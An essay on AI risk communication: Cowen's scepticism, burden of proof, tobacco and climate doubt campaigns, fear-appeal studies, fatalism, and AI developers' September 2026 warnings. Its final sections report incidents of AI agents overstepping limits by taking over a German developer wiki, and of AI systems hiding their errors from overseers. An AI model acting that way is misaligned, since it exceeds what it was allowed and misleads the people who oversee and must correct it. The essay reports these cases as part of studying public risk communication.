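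Cowen is right to object that he never argued AI will be fine because nobody can predict it. But his argument is weak where it treats an AI catastrophe as one "distant possibility" among all the futures one could imagine, because a catastrophe could happen in many ways. If there were forty ways, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 40%. And if the uncertainty is so deep that nobody can assign odds, nobody is justified in calling a catastrophe unlikely.

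His comparison with the printing press also conflates two kinds of prediction. A contributor to *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that engineers can warn that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. Predicting whether a given AI system will stay under control is more like predicting a meltdown, although engineers understand reactors far better than AI systems.

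### When ignorance favours optimism

It is sometimes reasonable to be confident in something without knowing how it works. Most airline passengers couldn't explain how a plane stays up, and they are right to expect a safe landing. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, explains why such confidence isn't always justified. Aviation is a "default-success" case, because decades of engineering have made accidents rare and an accident usually requires several failures at once. A new computer program is a "default-failure" case, because it usually crashes the first time it runs, and fixing one bug leaves others that would each crash it on their own.

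A little arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, but thinks there is a 50% chance that her analysis is wrong. What she should believe overall depends on how often things go badly when she is wrong:

- If things go well by default, with a 1% chance of disaster, the total is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.
- If things go badly by default, with an 80% chance of disaster, the total is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%.

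The less someone trusts their analysis of AI risk, the closer their estimate should move to what they would assume without it. Admitting ignorance about AI is therefore reassuring only to someone who already thinks that AI goes well by default.

Experts disagree about whether engineers can keep AI safe as it becomes more capable. According to *Why They Disagree*, Yann LeCun expects very capable AI to arrive gradually, so engineers can improve its safeguards as they go. Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. History doesn't settle the matter, because the risk it suggests depends on which precedents people choose. Alexander notes that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming, which suggests a risk near zero. He also notes that each time one human-like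 species gave rise to a more intelligent one, the newcomer wiped out its predecessor, and that precedent suggests a risk near 100%.

A commenter called titotal gave Langosco a good reply on behalf of the optimists. For AI to destroy or enslave humanity, people have to build a powerful enough system, it has to rebel, it has to win, and it has to choose to kill or enslave everyone. Anyone who puts the overall chance at 90% must be, on average, about 97% sure of each step, given the ones before it, since 0.97 to the fourth power is about 0.89. Someone who is really uncertain about these steps should be less sure than that.

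This is a strong argument against near-certain doom, and Langosco accepted the arithmetic but disagreed about how doubtful the steps are. It is a much weaker argument for dismissing the risk. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 50% chance would still arrive at a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

### Who has to prove what

Sceptics can fairly object that if failing to rule out a disaster justified alarm, it would justify alarm about anything. An opponent of a new vaccine can always say that nobody has proved it harmless over thirty years. There is also a political version of this objection. According to the interview summary that Cowen (2023) posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, people worried about AI need a more convincing case, and are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is "far from certain".

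Philosophers call the extreme form of the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your money and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the loss. To avoid paying every such stranger, people need a rule about who has to prove what, and how strong the evidence must be.

Institutions set their rules according to which mistake is worse. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price borrows two examples from his colleague Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price concludes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

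Price suggests a "very crude" upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, which is 12,000 times that limit. Price replies to the Pascal's mugging objection that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny and that many of those raising the concern are leading scientists in the field.

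This answer justifies studying the risk, but it doesn't settle how much a government may restrict people because of it. Banning a technology should require a stronger case than testing it. The case for a ban should also face the same scrutiny as the case for going ahead, because for every imagined catastrophe from building AI, someone can imagine a plague that only AI could have cured. If neither story has any evidence behind it, they cancel out, so the decision should depend on the evidence each side can add.

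Regulators of other dangerous technologies put the burden of proof on the developer, but they don't require proof that an accident is impossible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years of operation, so a critic can't block a reactor merely by imagining a meltdown.

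This rule is difficult to apply to AI because alignment cannot yet be guaranteed. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out, alignment research has to show what nobody can make a system do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* accepts that developers cannot yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore stop such models. Someone who finds that too severe can argue for a looser threshold, but the lack of proof is not evidence that the models are safe.

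### When uncertainty supports precaution

An improbable risk can still call for action if the possible loss is large enough. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is the probability of the disaster, times the loss the disaster would cause, times the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

Take a loss of 10,000 units and a precaution that costs 20 and halves the risk. It pays for itself if the probability is above 20 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.4%. The table changes one thing at a time, with invented numbers:

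| Situation | Average probability | Loss | Share of risk removed | Expected saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on the risk | 1% | 10,000 | 50% | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| 90% chance that the risk is zero, 10% chance that it is 10% | 1% | 10,000 | 50% | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| The precaution barely works | 1% | 10,000 | 5% | 5 | 20 | No |
| The precaution is expensive | 1% | 10,000 | 50% | 50 | 200 | No |
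| The loss is small | 1% | 100 | 50% | 0.5 | 20 | No |

Being unsure whether a danger exists does not make it negligible. In the second row, a minister thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right as the people who are worried. She should still pay for the precaution, because a one-in-ten chance of a 10% risk is equivalent, on average, to a known risk of 1%.

Cowen's best arguments belong in the third and fourth rows. If AI development is happening anyway and no international agreement is possible, a halt in one country would remove little of the risk, and it might also give up large benefits. These are reasons to reject a halt even if the risk is high. They are weaker reasons to reject measures that sacrifice less, such as alignment research, which Cowen supports.

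Nobody knows the real value of *p* for AI, but the break-even point is useful without it. A sceptic who opposes the precaution in the first row has to be confident that the risk is below 0.4%, which is a much stronger claim than saying the risk is unknown.

### Doubt as a delaying tactic

Research always leaves some questions open, so anyone who wants to postpone a decision can point to real doubts. The tobacco industry learned to do this after studies in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill persuaded the heads of the largest American cigarette companies that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. In 1954 they set up a research committee, which paid for studies and publicized scientists who doubted the link.

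The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 document, reproduced in part in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, that "Doubt is our product." As long as the question seemed open, the companies didn't need to convince smokers that cigarettes were safe. They used the lack of proof again decades later, when dying smokers sued. According to the historian Robert Proctor in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), their new defence was that everyone had always known smoking was bad but nobody had proof, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

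Part of the method is to demand more certainty than any study can provide. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* examined what two tobacco companies told the British government when it was considering plain cigarette packets. The companies judged individual studies by perfectionist standards and ignored how consistently the studies agreed. Gilbert's (2009) review of David Michaels's book *Doubt Is Their Product* describes businesses pressing for scientists to explore every uncertainty before governments decide anything.

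Opponents of climate policy used uncertainty in a similar way. Testimony to the US Senate Budget Committee quotes an Exxon strategy from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, and a 1991 plan by coal and electricity companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The most detailed example is the American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (1998), a leaked draft by a group that included people from Exxon, Chevron and several campaigning organisations. The group wanted to stop the United States from joining the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases, and proposed spending millions of dollars to brief journalists, politicians and teachers. It defined "victory" as the point when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science" and these had become conventional wisdom.

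The planners had a poll to support this approach. Among 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of a long-term change caused by humans. This is weak evidence of how views change, since the question was one-sided and the planners reported no comparison group. Still, it shows that they expected doubt about the evidence to increase opposition to the treaty. The statement didn't say that the climate was safe, and left listeners to draw that conclusion themselves.

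An AI developer could delay regulation in the same way by saying, truthfully, that nobody has proved its systems dangerous. Even a developer that doesn't want to delay regulation can make a statement that others quote for that purpose. The same evidence could be described as "There is no proof that this model is dangerous" or as "Our tests cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they don't cover, so we are limiting what the model can access." The second statement specifies what the tests haven't established and what the developer is doing about it, and is harder to quote as a reason for doing nothing. It also helps to say in advance how much evidence would be enough for a decision, so that nobody can keep raising the standard.

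*The science of spin*, a review of campaigns like the tobacco industry's, defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting *knowable* facts. Much of what people dispute about advanced AI is not yet knowable, so the history of tobacco is not a reason to treat every sceptic about AI as a lobbyist.

### The Seismic message test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how people react to warnings about AI. The test was run by the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs scored highest on average and existential risk lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among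 people aged 18 to 24.

The test used best–worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its share of "worst" picks from its share of "best" picks. A message shown 1,000 times and picked as best 200 times and as worst 350 times would score 20% − 35% = −15%.

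This method stops people from giving every message top marks, but it only ranks the messages against each other. Each question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance out around zero and some messages must fall below it, however persuasive they all are.

Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 30% would sign after reading one about jobs, and 20% after reading one about extinction. The extinction message doubles the number of signatures but still ranks below the jobs message. It would also rank below the jobs message if it put people off and only 5% signed. Best–worst scaling can't distinguish these two cases because it only compares messages with each other, so a low rank doesn't show that a message makes people dismiss the risk.

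Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which doesn't look like general dismissal of the risk. The sample of three messages per theme is small enough that one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

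### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI does today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* had also made this complaint. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. A comparison group read no headlines, so the researchers could check whether the warnings backfired.

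People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both increases are small, but if the reading had led people to dismiss the risk, the ratings would have fallen.

The results for present harms were less clear. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how much impact present harms would have by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the complaint. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). In the third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher with the headlines, a difference that could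 easily have been chance.

The experiments therefore give no consistent evidence that warnings about catastrophe make individuals care less about present harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still be distracted, for example in what they fund or regulate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that some distraction is possible if a warning is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms.

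Neither Seismic nor Hoes and Gilardi compared a confident warning with one that admitted uncertainty, so the effect of the admission is still unknown. Participants in the third experiment reasonably thought existential risks much less likely than present harms, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal if they were to happen. The ten-point scale may have left too little room at the top to separate them. If the ratings are accurate, though, the argument for taking precautions against improbable risks will not persuade these people, because it depends on seeing that extinction would be far worse than biased software or lost jobs.

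## When warnings lead people to give up

Some people accept a warning about AI but do nothing because they think a bad outcome is inevitable. A speaker who admits that nobody can guarantee alignment may worry about encouraging this *fatalism*, since a listener who has given up helps a safety effort no more than one who dismisses the risk.

Fatalism is easy to confuse with fear, pessimism or a high estimate of the risk. Fear often makes people act, while a fatalist can be calm. Pessimists and people who think the risk is high may still believe that effort would improve the odds. Selsam, for example, thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would probably destroy humanity, but that people could still prevent this.

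Whether someone is a fatalist depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is if nobody tries to prevent it, and how likely they think it is if people do try. The people in this table are invented.

| Person | Chance if nobody acts | Chance if people act | Fatalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40% | 10% | No |
| Very pessimistic | 95% | 80% | No |
| Fatalistic | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| Unworried and passive | 2% | 2% | No |

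The very pessimistic person expects a catastrophe but has a strong reason to act, because action would lower the risk by 15 percentage points. The unworried person, like the fatalist, sees no point in acting, but expects things to turn out well. If a survey measures only p(doom), researchers could easily mistake the pessimist for a fatalist.

### From "no guarantee" to "no point"

Nobody can guarantee alignment, but a fatalist can wrongly infer from this that alignment will fail, and then wrongly infer that nothing anyone does matters.

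The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that alignment will fail. Predicting failure requires separate reasons, such as Selsam's argument about unintended goals, and people can dispute those reasons.

Even someone who is sure that an AI system will turn out misaligned has reasons to act. The harm it does will depend on what it can access, how soon people notice the problem, and whether they can shut it down. The MIT Press Reader's *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* makes a similar argument about global warming. Missing the 1.5°C or 2°C target doesn't make further effort pointless, since 1.7°C is still better than 1.9°C. The comparison only partly fits AI, because human extinction is all or nothing, but people can still lower its probability. A measure that cut the probability of AI killing 8 billion people from 50% to 45% would save 400 million lives on average.

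The fatalist also has to assume that someone will build the dangerous system whatever happens. A person who is sure alignment will fail but thinks governments could stop companies from building such systems has good reason to campaign for them to do so. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the future feels foreclosed*, cite scholars who see the story that AI is inevitable as a strategic move by the technology industry that shuts out other possible futures and strengthens the industry's power. But people can believe the story without becoming fatalists. Cowen thinks AI development is "happening anyway" and still supports work on alignment.

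Fatalism can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a town council will hold a hearing if 400 people sign a petition, and 500 residents want one. If 150 of them don't sign because they expect the petition to fail, it gets 350 signatures and fails, and they appear to have been right. The philosopher McKinnon argues that unsound judgements lie behind a related kind of despair, in which people lose hope of making a difference to climate change by reducing their own emissions.

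Fatalism is sometimes correct. If astronomers found a huge asteroid a day before impact, nobody could do anything about it. But nobody has equally strong evidence that it is too late to act on AI.

### Danger control and fear control

Bad reasoning can lead people to fatalism, but they may also give up because a warning frightens them and offers no way out. The communication researcher Kim Witte built a theory of this process, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She wanted to explain why fear appeals, which are messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation, sometimes work and sometimes fail.

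*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) describes how people respond to a warning. They first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the rest of the message. In 1988, for example, American health authorities announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they thought that radon wasn't very dangerous and that their own homes had less of it than average.

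If the threat seems serious, people then judge efficacy, which has two parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action would work, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out. If the message doesn't cover these, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs.

What they do next depends on how the two judgements compare:

- If efficacy seems greater than the threat, people try to control the danger. Someone who learns that she is at risk of skin cancer, and believes that sunscreen prevents it, wears sunscreen.
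- If the threat seems greater than efficacy, people try to control their fear instead. They avoid thinking about the danger, deny that it exists, or reject the message as manipulation.

Witte calls the point where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy the *critical point*. People who feel very capable of dealing with a danger never reach it, so stronger warnings keep making them more willing to act. People who feel helpless reach it almost at once. Those in between respond well to warnings up to a certain strength and then stop trying. If Witte is right, a speaker who makes a warning more frightening without saying what anyone can do about the danger may discourage people who were ready to help. Helplessness could lead to dismissal as well as fatalism, because denying a danger is one way to stop being afraid of it.

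Witte suggests that people see nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology as serious threats that little can be done about, because they dread them and know little about them. Advanced AI probably belongs in the same group. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. But when pollsters asked people near two French nuclear sites what they wanted to know about, only 11% said the risk of an accident, while 40% said how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43% said accident prevention and the effects of radiation. An AI company that answers public fears only with safety scores may be making the same mistake.

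The theory fits AI less well in other ways. People can protect themselves from the sun by wearing sunscreen, but they can't protect themselves from a misaligned AI by changing their own habits. For AI, efficacy means believing that governments and developers could control the danger and that ordinary people can get them to do so. Witte also counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear. But a protest might get the reactor closed, and when only collective action can reduce a danger, protesting may be the most practical response.

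Threat and efficacy also have no common scale, so nobody can predict where the critical point lies. If a warning fails, a supporter of the theory can always say that it went past that point.

The essay *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* applies the theory to lawmakers. It suggests that those who think the risks of AI are severe but doubt that regulation would work will tend to put off decisions, though it has no data on whether this happens. It also argues that there is reason for confidence in regulation, because American lawmakers managed to regulate railways, electricity and nuclear power without mastering the engineering.

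### Whether fear appeals backfire

Witte's theory predicts that frightening messages without a solution often backfire. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this by combining 127 articles with 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured whether their attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved towards what the message recommended. A positive *d* means the more frightening message worked better.

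| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |
| Environmental and social topics only | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

Telling people that they could do something useful made fear appeals about twice as effective, as Witte would expect. But messages without this assurance still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, so extra fear seems to add little. The confidence interval is too wide, however, to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

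Results varied widely between experiments. In one by Self and Rogers, the fear appeal worked when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.64) and backfired when it was low (*d* = −0.55), as Witte's theory predicts. In another, by Wurtele and Maddux, the fear appeal worked best with no efficacy message (*d* = 1.42), and a message about self-efficacy eliminated the effect (*d* = −0.11). Each result comes from only about 40 people, so some of the variation is probably chance. An average can also hide a minority who respond badly. If a warning makes 60 people in 100 more willing to act and 15 give up, the average still rises.

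Researchers still disagree about how often fear appeals work and whether they change what people do or only what people say. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a 2021 paper, describes opponents who believe such appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that behaviour did change when messages stressed both how severe a danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader. However, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, in which the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

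These results come mostly from health warnings, on topics such as smoking, HIV and cancer. All the messages recommended an action, even those that gave no assurance it would work. "We cannot guarantee that this system is aligned" recommends no action, so its effect could be worse than the 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement.

### Doom and hope in climate messages

Climate change is a closer match for AI than smoking is, because no one can solve it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a comparison group that read a literary passage. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to produce negative emotions.

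The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but people who saw it planted fewer trees than the comparison group. The message also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate. Participants' average belief was already about 86 out of 100. Far fewer people are probably convinced that AI threatens humanity, so a pure doom message about AI might alienate a larger share of its audience.

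Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the doom message may have made the problem look so overwhelming that planting a few trees seemed futile. This would be fatalism, or something close to it, but they did not measure whether people felt helpless. Other results also cast some doubt on this explanation. Inviting people to work with others reduced tree planting too, as did asking them to write a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and neither seems likely to make people feel helpless. The letter also produced the largest rise in policy support.

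The interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete, so some people may have run out of time or patience. But some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so time doesn't fully explain them.

Hopeful messages may not motivate people more than gloomy ones. In Hornsey and Fielding's (2016) *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, 431 people received an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing global carbon emissions, which had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. People who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, but they were also less motivated to help reduce emissions. They did not feel any more able to make a difference.

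In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions were strongly associated with motivation and a sense of efficacy, and hope much less so. A survey can't show which caused which, but distress and helplessness evidently don't always go together.

News of progress can lead people to think that others are already solving the problem, but it doesn't show them what would help. An AI developer who follows every admission of uncertainty with news of better alignment scores might therefore make people complacent without making them feel more capable. Giving people a personal task doesn't always help either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) found that feedback on people's own carbon footprints, which environmental agencies widely promote, failed to change their behaviour.

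### An experiment with warnings about AI

Johanna Roniger tested fearful and hopeful warnings about AI for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

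| Outcome | What Roniger found |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed article, then the hope article |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | The fear article had the strongest effect |
| Intention to read or talk more about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

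The fear article raised the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9% and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. The effect might have been larger if readers had found the article more credible.

People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. So were people who thought it would be effective, as Witte's theory would predict. Average support was highest among people who read the hope article, which Roniger attributes partly to their finding it more credible and having more faith in regulation. An automated summary posted below her account reported this as a finding that hope creates greater support for regulation, but the differences in support between the articles could have been due to chance. Roniger also didn't randomly assign people's emotions or their faith in regulation, so people who already favoured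 regulation may have been readier to believe it would work.

Roniger asks readers to interpret the study's results with some caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods. A commenter added that because the study used only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

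Unlike the Seismic message test, this experiment had a control group, so it could have shown warnings reducing support for action. The warnings increased support, even when the article offered no hope. This is some evidence against the idea that frightening people about AI makes them give up, but it doesn't rule out fatalism, because someone can say in a survey that she supports a pause and still be certain it will never happen. The experiment also tested descriptions of catastrophe, so it can't show how people respond when a developer admits that nobody can guarantee alignment.

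### Powerlessness in recent surveys

Many Americans already feel they have little say over AI. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. According to New Space Economy (2025), 57% of them felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and only 13% felt they had a lot. But 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in 2024. The question was about AI in people's own lives, so someone who can't avoid a chatbot when she calls her bank could report little control without being fatalistic about humanity's future.

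The Next Web (2026) describes a newer Pew survey that comes closer to measuring efficacy. The survey found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that their government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that American companies could develop it responsibly. In Witte's terms, most people doubt that the main responses to the danger would work.

Many Americans who doubt that their government can regulate AI well still want it to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Only 17% thought that AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one, but 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate it. If both surveys are accurate, at least 32% of Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well and also want it to do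 more. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports similar attitudes in August 2026. Half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and 59% wanted strict regulation. The share who said they were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

Resignation may be more common in some groups. Siebold and colleagues use "AI resignation" to describe how young people can experience AI as inevitable and overpowering, which weakens their sense that they can influence the future. Such feelings may also affect politics. In research at the University of Vienna and LMU Munich, the more strongly people believed that AI was replacing human workers, the less satisfied they were with democracy and the less they took part in political debates about technology. Granulo, one of the researchers, told ScienceBlog that these beliefs are not fixed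 and could change if people heard that democratic choices can shape the course of AI.

Warnings can also have little effect on people's political views. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which some American adults read that AI was developing rapidly. Reading this made them expect automation somewhat sooner but barely changed their views on policy.

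No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people that alignment cannot be guaranteed makes them fatalistic. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read such a statement, with or without a description of what governments and developers could do, and then asking how likely a catastrophe is if nobody acts and how likely it is if governments and developers do. If the statement makes people fatalistic, more of them will say that a catastrophe is likely and that action would make little difference.

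## AI developers as the source of the warning

In September 2026, several people who build advanced AI said publicly that they could not guarantee that it was aligned. Unlike the statisticians and officials in most experiments on uncertainty, they were describing their own product, so the audience had to judge their motives as well as the message.

### Competence, honesty and self-interest

Psychologists have treated a speaker's credibility as two separate judgements since the early 1950s, when Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University studied persuasion. One is whether the speaker knows the truth, and the other is whether they will tell it. A used-car dealer, for example, may know exactly what is wrong with a car, but a buyer may not trust the dealer to say so.

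AI developers have inside knowledge of the technology but little public trust. The large companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so they often warn about progress that outsiders can't observe, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

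A distrusted speaker can still be persuasive by arguing against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal was far more persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power than for giving them less. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later distinguished two reasons for discounting what someone says. One is *reporting bias*, where the speaker knows the truth but won't say it, and the other is *knowledge bias*, where the speaker is sincere but has a one-sided view because of their background. In their 1978 study, people found a speech more persuasive when the speaker took an unexpected position.

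None of this research concerned AI, and it applies only when listeners know the speaker's interest. A criminal would clearly prefer weaker courts, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI company gains or loses when its staff call its product dangerous.

### The statements of September 2026

On 4 September, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

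Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured the employees. It called the incident a case of misalignment similar to others it had disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, it said it was "past time for us to define standards" and promised a framework.

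The framework came with six more incidents in the middle of the month. They included cases in which AI systems had hidden errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, the day after OpenAI's admission. He explained why alignment and monitoring remain unsolved, and wrote that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) points out that on the same day, the company reported that its AI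 agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried that it would.

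Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees of AI companies were generally more worried.

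| Statement | Main claim | How it treats uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's essay | No lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Explains what researchers don't know, and gives no probability of catastrophe |
| Coxon's resignation | People who build AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Says "could", gives no probability, and relies on what other people believe |
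| Hubinger's reply | The chance of this within a decade is above 10% | Gives a number and labels it as a personal view |
| OpenAI's incident reports | Particular systems misbehaved in particular ways | Describes past events, so the main uncertainty is how typical they are |

Pachocki's essay comes closest to saying that alignment cannot yet be guaranteed. Readers can judge each of his reasons for themselves, but they cannot check Hubinger's number or Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs. Axios called the warnings from Anthropic's staff vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". The incident reports are the easiest for outsiders to check. For example, researchers reconstructed the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history without OpenAI's help.

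### What happened to the qualifications

Hubinger qualified his warning, but many people never saw the qualification. TheWrap quotes him as adding, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems began to improve themselves. Axios quoted his estimate without the remark about present models, although it did tell readers that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

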